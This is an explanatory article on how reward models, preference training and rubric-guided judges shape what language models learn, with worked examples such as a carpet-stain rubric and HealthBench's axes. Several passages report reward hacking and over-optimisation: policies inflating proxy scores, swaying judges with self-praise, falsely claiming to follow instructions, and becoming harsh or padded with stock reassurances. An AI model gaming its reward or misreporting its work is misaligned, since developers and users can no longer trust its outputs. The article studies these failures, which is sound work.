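# How rubric-guided reward models shape what a language model learns to optimise

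## Reward models and training on preferences

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is, or takes two responses and picks the better one. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT. An assistant's language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but does little to make it useful. Given a question, it may continue in the style of a web page instead of answering. A later stage, called post-training, trains it to answer. In much of that stage, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns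 by trial and reward.

Since about 2024, many developers have scored responses using a rubric, a list of written criteria that a second language model checks each response against. They use these scores in a training method that researchers had already built around human opinion.

### Why comparisons and not a formula

A script can check whether a chess program won or a sum is correct, but there is no formula for scoring an answer to someone who asks how to regain enthusiasm for their career. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a reward based on the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but the robot will then often increase that reward without doing what the engineer wanted.

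ROUGE, for years the standard measure for summaries, is a rough formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that people rated summaries optimised for a score learned from human judgements as better than summaries optimised for ROUGE. They also pointed out that the usual objective for training a model to imitate human writing does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong one of two synonyms.

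So developers ask people for their judgments. Christiano and colleagues found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. They also tested whether reward models learn more from comparisons than from scores, using computed judgments instead of human ones. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. Comparisons are therefore preferable more because people can make them reliably than because reward models generally learn better from them.

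A preference pair (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better) doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often only the better of what the rater saw, and both responses may be wrong.

### RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to increase a reward derived from human preferences. Christiano and colleagues used it for simulated robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to the whole range of requests customers typed into GPT-3. The result was called InstructGPT, and the method used to train it became standard.

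1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set for this step held some 13,000 prompts.
2. The imitating model then produced several responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Four ranked responses yield six preference pairs, and nine yield 36.
3. The team fitted a reward model to those pairs. It was itself a language model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.
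4. The policy answered a third set of about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy in small, limited steps towards higher scores.

A developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and go round again.

Training uses a reward model because people are slow to give judgments, and reinforcement learning needs far more of them than anyone could pay for. In the robot and Atari experiments, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and the reward model extrapolated from that feedback to score the rest.

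Training on preferences worked, as contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The preference labels were still noisy, since two contractors agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had learned from and 70% accurate for other contractors, which is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

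### From pairs to scores

Raters supply choices and training needs numbers. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score $r$ and lets the gap between two scores fix the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% chance that A is preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Only the difference matters, as in chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who wins. A single score therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

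To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as hard.

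The formula implies that a large enough gap makes the rater's choice almost certain, but people misclick. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Some raters also mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers mostly discard this information by reducing the mark to chosen or rejected before training.

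### The KL penalty

A reward model is trustworthy, if at all, on responses like those it learned from. A policy that chases the score without restraint soon writes responses unlike any of them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For each response the policy receives

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL". The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. If a response has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the policy has made each one 10% more likely than it was, the logarithm is about 19. At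 InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the response loses 0.38 from its score.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to what the reward model saw in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, restate a known result about where such training ends up if it runs to its optimum:

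$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\,r/\beta}$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a one-point lead over a rival multiplies a response's odds against that rival by about 7.4. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the top-scoring responses receive nearly all the probability. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct a reward that favours the wrong responses.

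### GRPO and DPO

PPO needs an extra network, as a rule about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work in 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the algorithm standardises the scores within the group:

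$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{S}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $S$ is the standard deviation of its scores. The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses that score above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely. Four responses that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so their advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of which sentences affected the score. The KL penalty is usually added to the training loss rather than to the reward.

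Standardising can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. Four responses that score 0.50, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.46 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, although a reader might not be able to tell them apart. If all four score the same, their advantages are all zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training loss, notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. One variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

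Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, takes a shorter road and drops the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the optimal policy given above and solves for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where $s_c$ is the value of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen response, $s_r$ its value for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$:

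$$-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

If the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the expression inside the brackets is 0.14. That gives a predicted preference of only 53%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. DPO is simple and takes little compute, and developers have used it for many models, including Llama 3 Instruct. In its usual form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO scores responses sampled from the current policy.

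### A language model in the rater's chair

Both algorithms can train on preferences from a language model instead of a person. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. The lower price let people who could never have afforded to hire forty contractors enter the field.

A language model can take the human rater's place. The developer gives this model, called the judge, the prompt, the two responses and some instructions, and asks which response is better. MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length and the order of the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the judge also reads a principle from a written "constitution" and picks the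 response that fits it better. The developer then trains a reward model on the judge's picks, just as they would on human picks. Other developers skip the reward model and use the judge's verdict as the reward.

As judges, language models are inconsistent and tend to prefer their own writing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy with little bias, while model preferences are biased with little noise. Bias is a particular problem in training because random errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs, whereas the policy can learn to produce any feature of the text that the judge consistently favours.

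### The instructions behind the preferences

Human raters worked from written criteria before machine raters did, and those criteria shaped the reward years before anyone in the field talked about rubrics.

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short guide for each task, with priorities and tie-breakers. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and contractors used height to break ties. For the four-legged Ant, the first priority was standing upright. On the Ant task, human feedback clearly outperformed automatic feedback computed from the task's true reward, and the researchers attributed this to the instruction about standing upright.

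In an earlier project on summaries, the raters and researchers turned out to have different ideas of quality, and the policy learned the raters' idea. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

InstructGPT's labelling instructions are the fullest early example. They ask for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and explain each term. Being helpful includes writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Being truthful includes rejecting a false premise instead of calling the matter unclear. The instructions also cover conflicts between the criteria. In the version for the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness. However, outside high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice,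 a much more helpful answer wins if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless. The instructions amount to a weighted list of criteria, with the weights left to the contractor's judgement.

The priorities given to contractors also changed between training and testing. The reward model was trained on labels made under instructions that put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness because those were, in their words, "what we really care about".

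When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility". They did not test this by removing the instruction, and they said that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

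### The proxy reward

Training raises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality the developer wants but differs from it. Zhang and colleagues write $r$ for the proxy and $r^*$ for the true reward, which they note is inaccessible in practice.

InstructGPT's training objective was several steps removed from what users wanted. Contractors who had never met the users guessed what those users wanted, and judged responses by instructions that the researchers had written. A reward model approximated the contractors' choices, and the policy received only the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have aligned it to human values in general.

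Training a language model to score higher on a proxy reward can improve its responses, as it did for InstructGPT. With too much training, however, the score may keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. To detect this, they need an estimate of the true reward $r^*$, which they often get from a reference judge. The judge is a stronger model, or a panel of stronger models, that evaluates the policy but is never used to train it. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to apply the rubrics during training and the larger GPT-4.1 to compare the finished responses. They describe the resulting win rate as a proxy for the true reward.

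## What a rubric is and how it enters the reward

The rubrics that Zhang and colleagues gave to their judges derive from the marking schemes that teachers use on essays. A teacher with a rubric works through a list of smaller questions written beforehand, whereas one who marks by impression gives a single grade and may struggle to defend it. Each question is a criterion, and its weight sets how much it counts.

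Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, put this in symbols. For a prompt $x$, a rubric is a set of $k$ pairs:

$$\{(w_1,c_1),\ (w_2,c_2),\ \dots,\ (w_k,c_k)\}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is a function of the prompt and the response. It returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

The team, at the data company Scale AI, used language models to write about 40,000 such rubrics for questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have a weight of 5, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, and saying what the patient's test result means has a weight of 2. Each criterion is also labelled Essential,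 Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall concerns a likely mistake, and in training the researchers worded it so that a response meets the criterion by avoiding the mistake.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of a rubric: its criteria are in plain language, they have an explicit structure, each is separate from the others, and different judges can check them with the same result. In real rubrics, the criteria often overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion covers applying the formula and another covers showing the multiplication, so a response that meets the first will usually meet the second.

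### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric, such as MT-Bench's instructions to its judge, produces one overall verdict. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, for example truthfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. In an atomic rubric, each criterion is a single yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues treat holistic rubrics as forerunners of true rubrics because they leave the judge to divide quality into its parts.

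People agree more readily about narrow questions than about broad ones. Some of the earliest evidence comes from Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 23 written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had pairs of raters judge the same dialogues against the specific rules about harm and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement was modest in both cases, at 0.53 on whether a dialogue had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

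Dividing a rubric into very small criteria also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that, on tasks where completeness matters, judges who read a detailed rubric and gave one overall verdict did better than judges who ticked off atomic criteria. A judge who checks one item at a time can easily miss what the response as a whole leaves out.

Rubrics also differ in scope. Sparrow's rules apply to every conversation, whereas the bicarbonate rubric applies to only one question. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than models trained with a rubric for each prompt. They attribute this to the generic list missing what particular prompts required.

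A second comparison gave a similar result. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the same judge scored responses either on four fixed aspects (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) or on a yes-or-no checklist written for the prompt. The researchers trained the same starting model on each set of scores and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of precise formatting instructions. The model's average score fell from 77.3 to 74.6 after training on the fixed aspects and rose to 78.6 after training on the checklists. The checklist scores had an added advantage, though, because the researchers averaged the judge's score with a program's verdict for criteria that code can check, such as how often a letter appears.

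A rubric can also combine the two scopes. Early models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added one universal requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without padding, and in a suitable tone.

### What a rubric is not

A constitution is broader than a rubric. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses 16 principles about harm. Under one of them, the judge chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. That principle applies to any conversation, has no weight, and only makes sense as a way of choosing between two responses. The two categories can overlap, though. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, calls an itemised list of safety criteria "basically a safety rubric". *Open Rubric System* (Jia,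 Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term meta-rubric for a guideline on how to write rubrics, including which criteria to put first and which failings to treat as non-negotiable. A constitution of general principles could serve as a meta-rubric.

A reference answer is a single good response that a judge can compare with a new one. It shows one way of being right, but not which of its features matter. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' paper is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence stating that it is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, including one for explaining the polarity of the two solvents and one, labelled Important, for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a garbled word that the language model copied from the question.

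Turning reference answers into rubrics seems to help. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on a judge's ratings of each response against a reference answer, and another on ratings guided by a rubric derived from that answer. The first model scored 31.7% on HealthBench, a medical test graded with physicians' rubrics, and the second scored 35.9%. The test may favour training with rubrics because it also uses them for grading.

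A bare preference label records which response won, but not why. RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise what so many labels collectively encourage. A rubric, however, is something anyone can read, and they can object to a specific criterion.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues show that it is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a $c$ that a program computes. The program is more reliable than a language model as a grader, because persuasive text around an answer may change the model's verdict but doesn't affect a comparison of two numbers.

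### The carpet example

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" The developer has a rubric of five criteria for this prompt, and the policy has written two responses.

Response A is short and accurate, but it is poorly organised and leaves out the advice to test the cleaning solution on a hidden patch first. Response B is long and tidy, with numbered steps, and covers everything the rubric lists. It also includes the false claim that hot water does not harm wool, when hot water can shrink it.

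| Criterion | Label | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain | Essential | yes | yes |
| Warns against bleach | Important | yes | yes |
| Says to test a hidden patch | Important | no | yes |
| Is well organised | Optional | no | yes |
| Makes no false claim | Pitfall | yes | no |

The last two columns give the true state of each response, which a judge may assess differently. A developer can use this rubric in training in three ways, which differ in how much of the table's information they keep.

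### Labelling with a rubric

The oldest way to use written criteria is to give them to the people who label the preference pairs. InstructGPT's contractors labelled from written instructions in this way. The labels are then used to train a reward model, or to train the language model directly with DPO, without consulting the rubric again.

For judgments of harm, Bai and colleagues replaced the contractors with a language model and drew one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison. The model answered in multiple-choice form, and the team used the probability it gave each option as the label, so a less certain choice counted for less. They trained their reward model, which they call a preference model, on a mixture of 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

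The wording of the principles affected the policy. After too much training, the policy became overly harsh or padded its replies with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to steer the labelling model away from over-reactive and accusatory replies, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve, although they did not measure this. Such a change is slow because the developer must relabel the pairs, fit a new preference model and repeat the reinforcement learning.

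A year later, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) did the same with an analytic rubric. The team collected about 64,000 instructions and, for each, four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on the four aspects that the checklist researchers later borrowed, using a written description of each mark. The team averaged the four ratings into one score per response to train a reward model.

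To test whether rating separate aspects helped, Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on a single overall score from GPT-4 for each response. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on aspect ratings predicted the human choice 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the difference came from one set, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. The researchers suggested two explanations, which their experiment cannot separate. Rating by aspect may be more precise, or GPT-4 may have rated aspects more consistently because it saw all four responses together, whereas it saw only one at a time when giving overall scores.

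Atomic criteria written for one prompt can also guide labelling. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* scores two responses on every item of the prompt's checklist and takes a weighted average. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained the policy with DPO. DPO used only these labels, not the scores behind them.

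Suppose a labeller compares the two carpet responses, notices the claim about hot water and prefers A. The label records only that A beat B, and nothing from the table's five rows. Training on it with DPO makes all of A, including its disorder and missing patch test, more likely relative to all of B. A reward model is trained on this pair along with thousands of others. If long, tidy responses won most of those, it may score B above A, despite having been trained on the opposite label.

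The policy never receives the rubric's text, which affects it only through the labels used to train the reward model. A trained reward model takes little compute to run because it returns a score without processing any criteria, but a developer who dislikes its scores cannot trace them to a particular criterion.

### Comparing with a rubric

A judge can instead read the rubric every time it compares two responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, built a reward model from two 8-billion-parameter language models. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other uses the prompt, the rubric and both responses to judge which response is better.

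Judges are mostly more accurate when they can see a rubric. Liu and colleagues also tested off-the-shelf models on ten sets of preference pairs, with one model judging either directly or from a rubric that a second model had written. With the rubric, average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. The largest gain was on responses to precise instructions, from 13.2% to 42.5%. On one set of ordinary chat, however, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric seems to help most when a response must meet exact requirements, and it may distract a judge from an obvious difference.

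Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, require the judge to comment on each criterion in turn and give an overall justification before stating its choice. They train the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking the response that the dataset marks as preferred and for following this format. Neither reward depends on whether the comments are true. A judge could therefore learn to choose well while giving poor reasons, so developers can't assume that the comments explain the choice.

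The verdicts can train the policy in two ways. In one, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the pair is used for DPO if the judge picks the same winner both times. In the other, the policy first writes a baseline response by always choosing its most likely next word. It then writes several more responses with some randomness, and the judge compares each with the baseline in both orders. A response scores 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0 if it loses both, and 0.5 if the two verdicts disagree.

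Suppose A is the baseline and B is one of the later responses. The judge notes that both say to blot and both warn against bleach. It puts B ahead on the patch test and on organisation. If it has enough knowledge of wool to catch B's false claim, it puts A ahead on accuracy. The procedure doesn't specify how the judge should then weigh a Pitfall against an Important criterion and an Optional one. It may treat the false claim as decisive because of the labels and choose A, or it may choose B for leading on more criteria. B's reward is 1 if the judge chooses it and 0 otherwise, regardless of the margin.

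When a judge compares two responses using a rubric, the rubric's text stays in use throughout training, so a developer can edit a criterion and see the effect on the next verdict. However, the weights are only advice to the judge. In Jia and colleagues' method, the judge identifies how the two responses differ, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and marks the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. Ordinary code, rather than the judge, then makes the final choice by combining the marks using the weights. In their view, a judge that compares responses does not have to hold to one absolute standard across thousands of unrelated prompts, as a judge that scores single responses must.

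### Scoring with a rubric

In the most direct arrangement, the judge looks at one response at a time and answers yes or no to each criterion. Code adds up the weights of the criteria the response meets, and the sum is the reward. The developer does not train a preference model.

Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, came close to this. Glaese and colleagues trained a rule reward model that takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. They averaged these scores over the rules and added the result to the score of an ordinary preference model, along with programmed rewards for valid form and brevity. When they trained on the preference score without the rules, people liked the responses more, but the chatbot broke the rules more often. The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so.

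Including the rules in the judging model's input also improved its accuracy. When shown one dialogue that broke a rule and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only to label dialogues safe or unsafe. Still, Sparrow's rules were general, and the rule model had to be trained on human labels of rule-breaking.

Gunjal and colleagues needed neither those labels nor a preference model. For each prompt, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini judged them against that prompt's own rubric, and GRPO updated the policy. Until then, rubrics written for single prompts had served mainly to test models. They became a common source of reward from 2025, and by mid-2026 Chen and colleagues had surveyed dozens of variations. In one version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single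 rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their experiments, but the judge no longer gives separate verdicts, so the weights can't be applied exactly.

When a judge scores the carpet responses criterion by criterion, it does not compare A and B directly. A passes on blotting, bleach and truth and fails the other two criteria. B passes the first four, and also the fifth if the judge does not recognise that hot water shrinks wool. The weights then determine which response earns the higher reward, and the developer can look up exactly why.

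The policy usually doesn't see the criteria. It receives one number per response, so if B scores higher, training makes the sentence about hot water more likely along with the sentence about the patch test. Some methods do show the policy the criteria. Chen and colleagues describe one, RuscaRL, that puts the rubric in the prompt early in training and gradually removes it.

Scoring preserves more of the rubric than labelling or comparing, but it limits the reward to what the rubric contains. A labeller who finds B far too long for a simple question can penalise it, although no criterion mentions length. A judge that answers five yes-or-no questions cannot record that objection. A plain sum also doesn't account for how the criteria affect one another. B earns full credit for telling the reader to test a hidden patch, even if the reader then pours hot water over the rest of the carpet.

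## What rubrics reward besides factual correctness

Without the sentence about hot water in Response B, both carpet responses are true but not equally good. B tells the reader to test a hidden patch, which A leaves out, but A gets to the blotting sooner, which matters while the wine is soaking in. A reward for factual correctness alone gives the two the same score, so training favours neither.

A fuller rubric for the carpet question could cover eight qualities besides truth:

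| Quality | What it means | Sample criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The response contains what the reader needs | Says to test a hidden patch |
| Relevance | It leaves out what the reader does not need | Says nothing about cotton or leather |
| Length | It is as long as the situation calls for | Stays under 150 words |
| Clarity | The reader can follow it at first reading | Gives the steps in the order to do them |
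| Tone | Its manner suits the reader and the occasion | Does not scold the reader for the spill |
| Safety | Following it will not hurt anyone | Warns against mixing bleach and ammonia |
| Attention to the situation | It fits this reader's circumstances | Covers both fresh and dried stains |
| Instruction following | It does what the request specified | Gives three steps, if the reader asked for three |

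Chen and colleagues distinguish constraints stated in the request, such as a number of steps, from general qualities, such as clarity, and from users' unstated expectations. The patch test is an unstated expectation, because a user who doesn't know that a cleaning solution can discolour wool wouldn't know to ask for a warning.

A response can be entirely true and still fail badly on the other qualities that rubrics reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a rubric for a report on common network failures. Under this rubric, a good report describes several types of failure, explains their symptoms and gives concrete advice in a professional tone. The rubric also lists errors that a writer could make without stating anything false, such as including content unrelated to network failures or merely naming the failures without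 analysing them.

Length is hard to put into a criterion because a response can be too long or too short. Under the conversation rubric in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, an assistant fails if its responses are so long that they obscure key information or so brief that they seem dismissive. The judge has to decide which length suits the situation. A fixed limit of 150 words is much easier to check, but it will be wrong for some readers.

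### HealthBench's five axes

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines. Datasets like this are expensive, and Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubricon* that they can require hundreds of physicians.

Suppose a patient asks for a one-line answer on whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A model replies, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure."

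The reply does well on accuracy, which covers agreement with current medical knowledge. It does poorly on completeness, because an accurate answer may be inadequate if it omits a risk or a next step, and this one doesn't mention that ibuprofen can also harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets. Context awareness covers the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether the model asks for missing information. Here the model should ask which tablets the patient takes. Communication quality covers structure and a suitable technical level, and the reply's short, plain sentence does well on both. The reply also meets the request for one line, but instruction following on HealthBench means doing what the user asked without compromising medical safety, and omitting the kidney risk arguably compromises it.

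HealthBench has no separate axis for safety. It covers safety by requiring complete answers to mention risks and by limiting when a model should follow instructions. Its accuracy axis also rewards signalling uncertainty where the evidence is unclear or changing.

The axes let researchers see what a model is good at, but the points on individual criteria determine the score. Tkachenko and colleagues use a version of the weighted sum that also allows negative weights and divides the result by the total of the positive ones. If the positive criteria total 12 points, and a response earns 9 but also meets a criterion worth −5, such as "Tells the patient to stop taking the tablets", its score is 4/12, or 0.33. In their own rubrics, each criterion also has a category label, such as reasoning or safety. The label does not affect the score, so how much a category counts depends on the total points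 of its criteria.

Tkachenko and colleagues also report high agreement between their judge and experts who graded the same responses with the same rubrics. That agreement is about whether responses meet the criteria, so it can be perfect even when a criterion should not be in the rubric.

### Kimi K2's general rubrics

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2, it needed rubrics for almost any open-ended request, including creative writing. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 acts as its own critic, ranking its responses by comparing them in pairs. It uses core rubrics for general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of request.

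The core rubrics cover three qualities:

- **Clarity and relevance.** The response is succinct but fully addresses what the user wants. It uses brief paragraphs or compact lists, avoids long itemisation unless the task requires it, and gives a single answer when the user expects a choice.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement.** The response contributes to a natural dialogue, with relevant observations, sensible use of follow-up questions and a tone that suits the occasion.
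- **Objective and grounded interaction.** The response keeps to the substance of the request. It does not flatter the user or comment on the question itself, for instance on how odd it is.

None of the three concerns truth. Moonshot rewarded truth separately, using programs that checked solutions in mathematics and code, and a model trained to detect factual claims that the context does not support.

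The prescriptive rubrics forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good response. A sentence like "This answer covers every part of your request" adds no information, but it could sway a judge. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The report attributes this to the rubrics rewarding direct, decisive answers and to the prescriptive rules prohibiting disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The second explanation doesn't quite match the printed rules, which ban praise and self-justification but do not mention hedging. The critic may have been given a longer list, or it may have applied the rule against self-justification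 to anything a response says about itself. Either way, a policy trained with these rubrics could score lower for honestly expressing doubt.

In 2026 Moonshot extended the method to coding and search agents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists helpfulness, relevance to the context, an appropriate level of detail, strict instruction following and the look of generated artefacts among the qualities the judges assess. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy would not learn to satisfy just one. The K2 report had suggested that future versions might handle uncertainty better, but the K2.5 report does not list uncertainty among these qualities.

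### Disclaimers and doubt

HealthBench gives credit for expressing uncertainty where it is warranted, while K2's rubrics may penalise it as padding. Either treatment can be reasonable, depending on the sentence. A stylistic feature counts as part of a response's quality if the reader would be worse off without it, and as an artefact if it only raises the score.

A criterion that reads "Includes a disclaimer" gives the same credit to "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" and "This is not medical advice". Only the first gives the reader something to act on, and most readers would lose nothing if the second were removed. The second is easier for a policy to learn, though, because it fits any medical answer. A developer can avoid this by specifying what the disclaimer should contain, for example "Names the symptoms that call for a doctor".

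*DischargeSim* (2025), which tests how models talk to patients leaving hospital, has its judge penalise generic reassurance and template-like wording. Scores of 4.0 or more should be extremely rare and require every response to be empathetic and specific to the patient. The stock phrases that Bai and colleagues' over-trained policy produced would lose marks under this rubric.

Expressions of doubt are harder to judge than disclaimers, because whether they belong depends on how uncertain the answer is. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five public reward models treat them. These models score a response without reading a rubric. Four are recent, including the leader at the time on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa.

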